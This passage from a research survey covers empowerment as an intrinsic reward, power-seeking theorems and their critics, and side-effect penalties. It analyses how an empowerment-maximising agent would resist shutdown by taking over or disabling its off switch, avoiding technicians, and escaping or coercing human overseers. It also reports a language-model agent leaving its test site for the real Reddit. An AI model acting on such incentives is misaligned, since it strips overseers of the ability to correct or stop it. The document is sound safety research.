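The failures match the known weaknesses of each method, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Two of the ceilings were low because the settings were small. Three of the methods measure how much one action reveals under the recorded behaviour, not the quantity Garg and colleagues were trying to estimate. The adapted DADS chooses its labels after seeing the outcomes, so it could sort purely random outcomes into 15 groups and report full control. This probably explains why it reached its ceiling nearly everywhere.

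The new method's maps look sensible. Empowerment peaks around the ball and at the junctions of a maze, and it collapses at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. For a robot arm, it rises as the gripper approaches a block and falls while the arm carries the block, because the gripper has to stay closed. But Garg and colleagues could only judge the maps by eye, because computing the true values would mean searching over all policies, which is not feasible in these worlds. Mohamed and Rezende could check their estimates against exact values in small grids. A map that looks right could still be wrong by several bits, and it would be hard to choose the penalty in an unfamiliar world, where nobody knows what the map should look like.

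A less subjective test is whether the estimates help an agent explore. Garg and colleagues gave agents tasks that give a reward only when they reach a goal. Adding empowerment directly to the reward could keep an agent in a highly empowered state and away from the goal. They therefore trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere on the path that a given action belongs to, including the part before the action, and used its prediction as a bonus. This rewards an agent for heading to a highly empowered state without penalizing it for leaving afterwards. The weight of the bonus also falls to zero halfway through training, leaving only the task reward.

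The bonus improved a standard goal-reaching method in five of nine combinations of task and recordings, and made little difference in the other four. It improved random network distillation on three of the four tasks, and sped up learning for a third exploration method on two. Each result is an average over five runs with the best of several bonus weights. The standard method without a bonus had no such weight to tune, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Both football combinations were among the four that didn't improve, even though the peak around the ball was one of the most convincing features of the maps.

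## What agents rewarded with their own empowerment do

### Keys, lava and predators

An agent that seeks empowerment walks to the middle of an empty room or to the junction of a cross-shaped one, where it can reach the most cells. Mohamed and Rezende also tried worlds that contain moving dangers or things the agent can use. Their agent looked five steps ahead and chose actions greedily, and in most of these worlds it saw only pixels.

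One world has two rooms, a locked door between them and a key. Estimated empowerment is highest around the key until the agent picks it up, and then highest near the door. The first peak occurs because the option of picking up the key increases the number of final states the agent can reach. Suppose the agent stands on the key in a large open room, and picking it up takes one action. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells without picking up the key, or pick it up and reach 41 cells with it. That makes 102 possible final states, or 6.67 bits, compared with 61 states, or 5.93 bits, in a room without a key.

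If the agent can't drop the key, picking it up lowers the agent's empowerment back to 5.93 bits, unless the door is close enough to open. A strictly greedy agent could therefore stand over the key forever. An agent that plans further ahead would take the key if it expected enough extra empowerment near the door.

In another world, lava spreads from the bottom of a maze and eventually fills it. The agent can move or lay bricks, and it walls itself off at the entrance to a corridor. If lava reaches the agent, the simulation resets it, so its earlier actions no longer affect where it ends up. The wall keeps the lava out, so the agent's actions still have an effect. In a physics simulation, the agent and a predator are rolling balls, and the agent restarts at a random place whenever the predator catches it. Empowerment is highest away from the predator, so the agent flees. Neither world includes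 a penalty for getting caught. Mohamed and Rezende illustrate both behaviours with example runs, but they don't measure how often the agent survives. Shutdown also reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, so the same reward could lead an agent to resist it.

### Changing the surroundings

An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its environment. Salge and colleagues put agents in a three-dimensional world of blocks, like Minecraft's, and measured only their control over their own location, so moving a block has value only if it changes where the agent can go. For example, an agent at the bottom of a narrow pit has zero empowerment if it can't climb out. A single step cut into the wall might give it access to the whole landscape, but wouldn't help an agent that could fly.

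Agents with different bodies left recognisably different landscapes behind. Salge and colleagues compare this to a ruined city, where a visitor can tell from the stairs and doorways that humans built it. When the world contained hazards, the agents first secured their survival and then made more of the world accessible.

The agents estimated their empowerment by simulating random action sequences and counting the different places where these ended. If p(s) is the chance that a random sequence ends in s, then m sequences find about

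|S| − Σ (1 − p(s))^m

of the |S| reachable places. Suppose there are ten such places. If random sequences reach all ten equally often, 50 tries find 9.9 of them on average. If 91% of sequences end in the same place and 1% in each of the others, 50 tries find only about 4.6. The method therefore undervalues positions whose exits are hard to find by chance. Its randomness also led agents to different solutions to the same problem, which Salge and colleagues found useful in some cases.

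### Why the agents stay put

An agent rewarded for having options has no reason to use them. Empowerment measures what the agent could do from a state, and using an option usually means leaving that state. At a junction of four corridors, the agent could walk down any of them, but each step into a corridor lowers its reward, so it stays at the junction. A reward for effective empowerment would make the agent move, but only because that reward favours varied actions, and the agent would still be indifferent to what was at the end of a corridor.

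Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, observed an extreme case in a grid with walls, slippery ice and fatal lava. The agent started in a corner that it could leave only through a narrow gap between walls and lava, and it learned the transition probabilities by counting the transitions it observed. When rewarded for one-step empowerment, it stayed in its starting state over 10,000 steps, never dying but discovering almost nothing.

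The agent could turn left, turn right or go forward, and its state included the direction it faced. Three actions with three different results give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. This holds even in front of a wall, where trying to go forward leaves the state unchanged but turning changes the agent's direction. All safe cells therefore had the same empowerment once the agent knew them. Unfamiliar cells seemed worse because the model initially gave every outcome the same probability whatever the action, which makes estimated empowerment zero.

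An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. It explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with Dreamer, a system that learns a model of the world from images and trains its policy inside that model. For this agent, they computed mutual information under random actions instead of searching for the maximum. The empowerment reward now led the agent to explore its starting room but not to pass through the gap. Combining the rewards still helped, though less than before.

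Mantiuk and colleagues trained Dreamer agents on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of grid, then gave them tasks in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for predictable grids, while empowerment prepared them better for grids where walls or balls appeared at random. In the predictable grids, the empowerment agents had settled in a "comfort zone" far from obstacles or near the start. In the random grids, no position gave them much control for long, so they had to keep moving.

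Agents rewarded for information gain tended to fixate on the random objects. The Dreamer version measured how much each observation changed the agent's estimate of the current state. Random objects always change that estimate, so the measure stayed above zero for them, although in theory information gain is zero for noise that an agent already understands. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as either reward alone.

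### Empowerment before or alongside a task

A task can also give the agent a reason to use its options. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) calculated the empowerment of every cell in a small grid world and trained agents with these values as the reward. They then continued training each agent from the policy it had learned, but rewarded it for reaching a goal instead.

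The choice of horizon was a problem. With 32 steps, an agent could reach most cells from anywhere, so the map of empowerment was almost flat. Schneider and his co-authors therefore added up the values for many horizons:

E_λ(s) = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s)

Here Eₖ₊₁(s) is empowerment over k + 1 steps, and the sum runs from k = 0 to the length of an episode. The factor λ is at most 1, and smaller values give less weight to long horizons. If every cell has the same empowerment at some horizon, that horizon adds the same amount to each cell's sum, so the differences from shorter horizons remain.

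Schneider and colleagues tested five versions of standard learning algorithms and report that pretraining with long horizons let agents learn later goals from less data. One plausible reason is that agents learn to head for central cells, which are closer on average to a goal that could be anywhere, although they then have to unlearn staying there. The test also favours empowerment because the rewards were calculated exactly in a small grid, not estimated from a learned model.

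*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) uses empowerment to choose between actions, not as part of the reward. A policy trained on the task proposes N actions. The agent uses a learned model to score each action for empowerment, divides the scores by their average, and picks an action at random, favoring higher scores. Dividing by the average keeps the balance between task and exploration from shifting when the agent moves to a state with higher empowerment overall.

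With this method, empowerment affects which actions the agent tries, but the agent still learns their value from the task, so it has no incentive to loiter in a hall instead of delivering its parcel. A designer can also change the amount of exploration immediately, whereas a bonus in the reward takes effect only after the agent has learned from it. Kobayashi reports better performance on simulated locomotion tasks. Garg and colleagues deal with the same problem by fading out their exploration bonus during training.

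### What the agents' models learn

An intrinsic reward also determines what experience an agent collects, and so what its model can learn. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared the models learned with 24 different rewards. They let a Dreamer agent explore with each reward, then trained new policies for various tasks inside the model it had learned. If these policies worked well in the real environment, the exploration had produced a useful model.

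Keller and her co-authors sorted the 24 rewards into three families: nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards for reaching rarely visited states, and eleven "competency" rewards. The competency rewards were four versions of empowerment and seven skill-learning methods, including VIC, DIAYN and DADS. The researchers ranked every reward in six settings from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), then averaged the best four in each family. The averages were 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competency.

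How well the rewards worked depended on what the agents observed. When simulated robots had direct access to readings from their own bodies, many rewards led to policies as good as those of agents trained on the task from the start. Results were worse in Craftax, a survival and crafting game that the agents observed as images. The best reward there reached 51% of the task-trained agents' performance, and many competency and entropy rewards did no better than random actions.

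Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life, was the most successful pretraining reward in Craftax once agents had some practice on the game itself. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that started with a model pretrained on this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

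These results are weaker evidence about empowerment than about competency rewards as a whole. The competency average covers only the best four of eleven rewards, most of which are skill-learning methods. All four versions of empowerment look just one step ahead, and two of them don't search for the maximum. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues used a horizon of 64 steps to keep a simulated hopper standing. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency rewards did badly with images because variational estimates of mutual information are less reliable there. The rewards may also have done badly because agents stayed where they already had control, as in the comfort zones that Mantiuk and colleagues observed, and so collected little data about anywhere else.

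### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures the effective empowerment of language model agents but doesn't use it as a reward. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents ordinary tasks and tested whether empowerment could indicate their general ability in settings that have no benchmark.

An action is a piece of text, such as an instruction to move a disk or click on a link. A state is the situation in a game or on a website, which the agent sees as a written description. The future state is a random number of steps ahead, with shorter gaps more likely. Counting transitions works badly here because a program that compares strings treats every rewording of a description as a new state.

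Their estimator, EELMA, instead turns each text into a short list of numbers and trains two critics with InfoNCE. The critic f scores how well a future state fits the current state and the action together, and the critic g scores how well it fits the current state alone. The estimate is the average of

f(s, a, s′) − g(s, s′)

over the agent's recorded behaviour. The false alternatives come from other runs, so subtracting g is necessary to remove what the current state alone reveals about the future. The result is a difference between two approximations, so it is not a lower bound and can even be negative.

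Song and his co-authors checked EELMA against counts in a text-based grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. The rank correlations for individual states were between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions in the grid world, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting. For the reworded Tower of Hanoi, the typical error of 0.13 bits is hard to reconcile with the mean estimate of 0.025 bits, since the true mean was 0.295 bits.

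In both games, changes that improved the agents' performance tended to raise their effective empowerment. When agents had to act without first reasoning in writing, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.

The relationship was weaker on realistic tasks. Song and his co-authors ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. In three of the four areas they tested, empowerment correlated with task reward at 0.83 to 0.94, although four models are very few for a correlation. In the fourth, online shopping, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and area, the rank correlation was 0.39. For simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent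 visited, it was at most 0.16.

An agent can score high on empowerment without being good at its tasks. On a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly at its tasks but had fairly high empowerment because it left the test site for outside pages, including the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. That score is misleading as a measure of competence, but the behavior behind it would matter to someone monitoring the agent. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the retail tasks, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands. These commands produced a wide range of error messages, which EELMA counted as effects of the models' actions.

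Song and his co-authors also looked at which actions scored highest. They turned off automatic login on a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and use them to log in. An agent using GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a correct username doesn't give access without the right password.

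A monitor could use such jumps to flag when an agent gains access that nobody thought to list in advance. But a jump doesn't show why the agent wanted access, and here it needed to log in to do its assigned work. The measure also misses some kinds of power, such as influence over what other agents believe.

### Evidence from people

In 2023, Franziska Brändle and colleagues found that empowerment helped explain how people explored a video game in which players combine objects to make new ones. They treated an object as empowering if players could use it to make further objects. These players used their options to create more objects, unlike an agent that stands at a junction and never uses its options.

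Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested preferences more directly with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. The participants watched three machines turn a star into another star. The first machine made the same size of star whichever slot was used. The second made a large, medium or small star depending on the slot, and the third made one of the three sizes at random. Choosing the slot gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of control over the size with the second machine and none with the other two. The experiment can therefore distinguish a preference for empowerment from a preference for reliability or variety alone.

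When asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct new slot on the second machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. Both groups also tended to prefer this machine for making hats of different sizes and bulbs of different brightness. But these tasks required particular results, and only the second machine could produce the full range reliably, so people could have chosen it without valuing control for its own sake.

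Yiu and colleagues then asked participants which machine they would keep. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. For play, 59% of adults and 31% of children chose it. Only the adults showed a preference for play, as the children's choices were spread evenly over the three machines. The question about play comes closest to testing empowerment as an intrinsic reward, because it sets no goal.

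Studies of infants offer some evidence that an interest in control begins earlier. In experiments that Yiu and colleagues review, three-month-olds with one foot tied to a mobile by a ribbon varied their kicks and watched the results. In a more recent version, infants alternated between kicking and keeping still, which gave them less movement to watch but a better test of whether they were causing it.

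## Empowerment and the theorems on power-seeking

An agent may also seek control as a means to other goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power. Stephen Omohundro had described similar "basic AI drives" in 2008. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built an early formal model of such drives, in which an agent allocates resources among the regions of a world.

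The thesis is about agents with unknown goals. If an agent's reward is its own empowerment, control is the goal itself, and some of the same conclusions follow from fewer assumptions.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

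Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V\*(s) is the best discounted return the agent could get from s under R, and E is the average over R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent at a fork can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and it can't come back. Each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of one reward, 1/2. In the right room it can settle in either of two states, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two rewards, 2/3. The left room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the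 other after each visit. From the state where it can stay, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.588 when γ = 0.9.

### A vote among reward functions

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the agent is certain to be rewarded for being off and for nothing else, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. The resulting set of reward functions is its orbit.

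Suppose some reward function makes the left room better than the right. Swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes the right room better, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. Each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many members of any orbit favour right as favour left.

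The general theorem uses visit distributions, which list how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s. Suppose that swapping pairs of state labels turns every visit distribution that is available from s′ and uniquely best for some reward function into a member of F(s). Then s has more POWER than s′ at least as often as it has less, in every orbit and at every discount factor. An orbit here is the set of shuffled versions of one distribution of rewards.

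A related theorem compares two actions, a and a′. If the options available after a include a copy of all those available after a′, then a tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to its starting state after a′. Action a also tends to be optimal, provided a and a′ are the only ways to reach the states that follow them.

An exact copy must match the timing of every visit, which few environments allow. The condition is easier to meet when the agent cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1), because brief visits then don't matter. Suppose D and D′ are sets of long-run visit patterns, D contains a copy of D′, and neither set shares a state with any other pattern that could be strictly optimal. Then, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in D as in D′.

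Shutdown is one of the simplest long-run patterns, since the agent stays in a single state forever. If the agent could instead settle in either of two other states, no orbit contains more reward functions that favour shutdown than favour the alternatives, and some contain fewer. The same reasoning explains why most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's score, would lead a Pac-Man player to avoid the ghosts.

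The theorems assume optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and the long-run result is about where an agent ends up rather than how it gets there. An action that leads to more POWER may not be more likely to be optimal. In a counterexample by Turner and colleagues, two actions lead to states with POWER of 3/4 and 2/3. The action that leads to less POWER is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the other action is usually a detour.

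### Decision-makers that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if reshuffling the parameter can redirect its choices from the first set to the second.

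In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and an outcome the player survives has the highest in the other four. More generally, suppose each parameter that favours set A has n reshuffled versions that favour set B, and no two parameters share a version. An orbit is the set of all reshuffled versions of one parameter. In every orbit, at least n times as many parameters then favour B as favour A. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, suppose a player greedily picks the most rewarding of five opening moves. In every orbit, at least four times as many parameters lead the player to choose one of the other moves as lead it to choose "down".

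A procedure that picks outcomes at random also meets the condition, but one that always chooses death doesn't, because no parameter can redirect it. An agent that maximises its empowerment is similarly hard to steer away from seeking options, because its reward contains no values for particular outcomes that a designer could swap. The designer can change the horizon or the variables that make up the state, but the agent will still prefer more control over those variables.

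### POWER and empowerment compared

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stays with the outcome forever, and the rewards of the outcomes are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. POWER is then the expected reward of the agent's best choice. With k outcomes that the agent can reach for certain, this is the average of the largest of k random numbers, k/(k + 1). Empowerment is log₂ k. Both increase with k, so they rank these situations in the same order, but they can disagree when outcomes are uncertain:

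| What the agent can do | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 1 outcome | 0.500 | 0 |
| Choose among 2 outcomes | 0.667 | 1 |
| Choose among 4 outcomes | 0.800 | 2 |
| Choose among 64 outcomes | 0.985 | 6 |
| Take either of two actions, each of which produces its own outcome 80% of the time | 0.600 | 0.278 |
| Get outcome A for certain, or gamble evenly between A and B | 0.583 | 0.322 |

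POWER and empowerment rank the last two rows in opposite orders. With two outcomes, POWER is 1/2 plus one-sixth of the amount by which the agent's choice can change an outcome's probability. That amount is 60 percentage points for the two unreliable actions and 50 for the gamble, so the unreliable actions give more POWER. Empowerment also depends on how well an outcome identifies the action. In the last row, B can only come from the gamble, so it identifies the action with certainty, which neither outcome does for the unreliable actions.

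The two measures can also rank risky choices differently, because POWER cannot exceed 1 here, while each doubling of the number of options adds one bit of empowerment. Suppose an agent can either have four options for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of 64 options or only one. The gamble has a lower average POWER than the certain choice (0.742 compared with 0.8) but a higher average empowerment (3 bits compared with 2). If having one option means being switched off, an agent that maximises its average empowerment would accept a 50% risk of shutdown by taking the gamble.

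Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment requires a choice of horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps alternating between two values as the horizon grows. They also describe two worlds with equal empowerment, only one of which lets the agent choose an early state independently of a later one. POWER is higher in that world. They acknowledge that empowerment measured over whole trajectories would also differ between the two worlds.

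### Would the agent resist shutdown?

For an agent whose only reward is its own empowerment, the argument for resisting shutdown doesn't need an average over reward functions. It has four premises:

1. The agent has zero empowerment when it is off.
2. Its planning and its model of the world extend to the shutdown.
3. It can make the shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the empowerment it would otherwise lose.
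4. Empowerment still determines its behaviour when someone tries to switch it off.

The first premise follows from the definition of empowerment. Once the agent is off, it can't affect what happens next, so it has in effect one reachable state and log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. Mutual information is never negative, so no state has less. The theorems on POWER show only that shutdown is unattractive under most reward functions, whereas here it has the lowest possible value under the agent's only reward function.

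An agent that uses an estimate of empowerment may not value shutdown this way. With four equally likely skills and a decoder that gives the correct one a probability of 10%, the skill reward is log₂(0.1 × 4) = −1.32 bits. An agent that expected to keep receiving this reward would gain by shutting down and receiving zero.

An agent that is about to be switched off still has some empowerment. On the open grid with a horizon of five steps, suppose a technician will switch the agent off after two moves and leave it where it stands. The agent can still choose among 13 final cells, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment instead of 5.93. If the agent controlled the switch itself, its empowerment would rise to 6.67 bits, the same as when it stands on a key, because it could also choose to be off. The agent therefore has a reason to take control of its off switch rather than destroy it, even though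 using the switch would end all further reward.

The second premise fails for some existing designs. Jung and colleagues used horizons of three to five actions, and Mohamed and Rezende's agent looked five steps ahead. A technician who will arrive in ten steps to shut down a greedy agent with a five-step horizon makes no difference to its choices. But an agent can plan further ahead than the horizon over which it computes empowerment. If it gets 3 bits per step and its discount factor is γ = 0.9, its discounted total is 30 bits if it keeps running and 19.5 if it is shut down after ten steps. It would give up as much as 10.5 bits to prevent the shutdown, even if it computed each empowerment value over only one step.

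Empowerment gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown only if its learned model also predicts that shutdown will stop its actions from having effects. An agent usually records nothing while it is off, so its training data may contain no examples of shutdown, and its model may predict that its actions will go on working. Hiding the switch from the agent's sensors does not reliably prevent avoidance. If a log or an outside camera keeps recording, the agent could learn that its position stops responding to its actions after a technician comes near. It would then have a reason to avoid technicians, much as Mohamed and Rezende's agent fled from the predator, even if its model did not represent the switch.

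The third premise depends on the agent's opportunities. If none of its actions affects the chance of shutdown, the incentive makes no difference to what it does. Suppose the agent again gets 3 bits per step with γ = 0.9, but there is a 5% chance of shutdown at every step. Its discounted total is 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 20.7 bits, compared with 30 if it disables the switch. If nobody can use the switch in the meantime, the agent would spend three steps with zero empowerment on disabling it, for a total of 21.9 bits, but not four steps, for a total of 19.7. Mohamed and Rezende's lava world offers some indirect support for this premise, because their agent gave up access to part of the maze when it built a wall that kept it alive.

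The fourth premise is the most uncertain when empowerment is only a training aid. Garg and colleagues reduced their empowerment bonus to zero halfway through training. If the agent then learned an optimal policy for its task, the bonus would have no lasting effect on its incentives. In practice, the agent might keep some habits from the earlier phase, such as avoiding states where it has little control. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue that reward afterwards. An agent trained on empowerment might therefore not seek it in new situations.

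Potential-based shaping also leaves the optimal policies for a task unchanged, so it adds no incentive to resist shutdown. The task itself may still create one, because an agent can't finish the task after it is shut down.

### Other people as a source of noise

An agent's empowerment also depends on what other people do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit for a person assisted by a robot, and the same formula applies with the roles reversed. If b is the person's action and π(b | s) is the chance that they take it, the agent's channel is

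p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the person's possible actions. Anything the person does that the agent can't predict or influence acts as noise.

Suppose a switch works perfectly on its own, but a person's interference makes it fail 10% of the time. Locking the person out would nearly double the agent's empowerment, from 0.531 bits to 1 bit, but would raise its POWER only from 0.633 to 0.667.

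Deliberate correction has a similar effect. If the person wants the switch up and resets it half of the times the agent puts it down, the agent has the same 0.322 bits as in the gamble above. If the person always resets it, the agent has 0 bits. Human oversight often involves this kind of correction, so an agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to escape it.

However, other people can also increase an agent's empowerment. A person who reliably carries out any of eight requests gives the agent 3 bits of control over what they do. A person who always does the opposite of what the agent asks can be just as useful, because the agent can ask for the opposite of what it wants. The agent therefore has an incentive to make people predictable or responsive. Removing them is one way to do that, but persuading or coercing them could work better.

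In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a group ordering pizza to show that one person's power doesn't have to reduce another's. If everyone would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each person has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer, because one person can then guarantee an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Conflict can also arise without a hostile aim. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) prove that an assistant lowers a bystander's effective empowerment if it often enough chooses actions that benefit its user at the bystander's expense.

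### Having power and pursuing it

Critics of instrumental convergence argue that the theorems don't show how real agents would behave. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

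Gallow then considers an agent with randomly selected desires. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. With more acts or a sequence of choices, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later. None of these is a general bias towards survival or power. The bias towards leaving less to chance might even favour the agent's destruction, if the world would be more predictable without the agent.

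Most of this criticism doesn't apply to an agent rewarded for empowerment, because its desires aren't random. It wants more choices later, and it doesn't value predictability as such. A world that is certain to stay the same whatever the agent does gives it 0 bits of empowerment. Gallow's point about time and risk still applies, so an agent might leave its off switch alone if disabling it took too long or was likely to fail.

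*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a reply for agents with other goals. It models human override as a loss to the agent and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence, without needing a probability distribution over goals. It acknowledges that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. The size can be calculated for an agent that maximises its own empowerment, as in the example where disabling the switch was worth three steps but not four.

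### Rankings that depend on the goal

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He models choices as a decision tree in which every plan leads to a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position's set of lotteries extends the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually gives more power than death in this sense, because a living agent can, roughly speaking, get the results of being dead by doing nothing.

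But many pairs of positions can't be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney's proof compares two ways of influencing a lottery. With four possible outcomes, they work as follows:

- **Removing an outcome:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
- **Boosting an outcome:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

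An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers to remove that outcome, which guarantees a good result, because boosting another outcome succeeds only 5/6 of the time. If an agent wants only one outcome, it prefers to boost that outcome, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 if it removes a different one. The two agents choose differently, so no single ranking of the options can predict both choices.

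With independent uniform rewards, POWER is exactly 0.6 in both positions. Empowerment is 0.415 bits for removing an outcome and 0.208 bits for boosting one, so an agent that maximises empowerment would remove an outcome, even though many agents with ordinary goals would boost one. Empowerment ranks every pair of positions, but Tarsney's result implies that it can't always predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

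Tarsney expects convergence to be a better predictor of behaviour for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few goals would make such power unattractive in itself. Convergence may be a poor predictor in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

### From seeking power to catastrophe

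Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that concerns about catastrophe depend on the claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than claiming that power would help agents achieve their goals, or that they would pursue some of it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things.

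Thorstad also questions what a majority of shuffled reward functions can show about a particular agent. An agent that values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if those values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of harmful permutations without making the agent more likely to have harmful values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some permutations may be more likely than others, but they suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

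The objection about permutations doesn't apply to a reward for empowerment, because the designer has chosen a reward that favours control. An agent with this reward also fits Thorstad's description of a dangerous agent unusually well. If empowerment is its only reward, it has no competing values to restrain it, and the reward for each doubling of its options never shrinks. Whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on its abilities and on whether harming people would increase or reduce its control.

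Thorstad's "Dreamland" thought experiment is a further challenge to the theorems. It replaces the off state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move between freely but never leave. The theorems would then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so designers could make an agent safe by giving it that option. If a sophisticated agent would instead see these states as equivalent and ignore them, then the number of reachable states is a poor predictor of its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown is weaker too.

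An agent that maximises empowerment would have an incentive to seek Dreamland if its sensors distinguished the states there. A thousand such states would give it as much empowerment as the dial with 1,000 settings, even if the choice between them were pointless. Dreamland might keep the agent out of people's affairs, but the agent would still lose all its empowerment if someone switched it off, so it would have the same reason to resist.

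## Preserving options as a constraint

Keeping options open can also serve as a limit on how an agent does a task. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room probably won't think to penalise it for every object it might break on the way. AI safety researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. Instead of listing them, the designer can subtract a general penalty for changing what the agent can still reach:

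total reward = task reward − β × d(s, b)

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state that represents how things would otherwise be, d measures how much the options in s differ from those in b, and β is the weight of the penalty.

### Measuring lost options

The simplest choice of d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so once an agent has broken an egg to make an omelette, breaking a hundred vases adds no further penalty.

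Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count how much the agent has put out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss across all |S| states:

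d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best discounted return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

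R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

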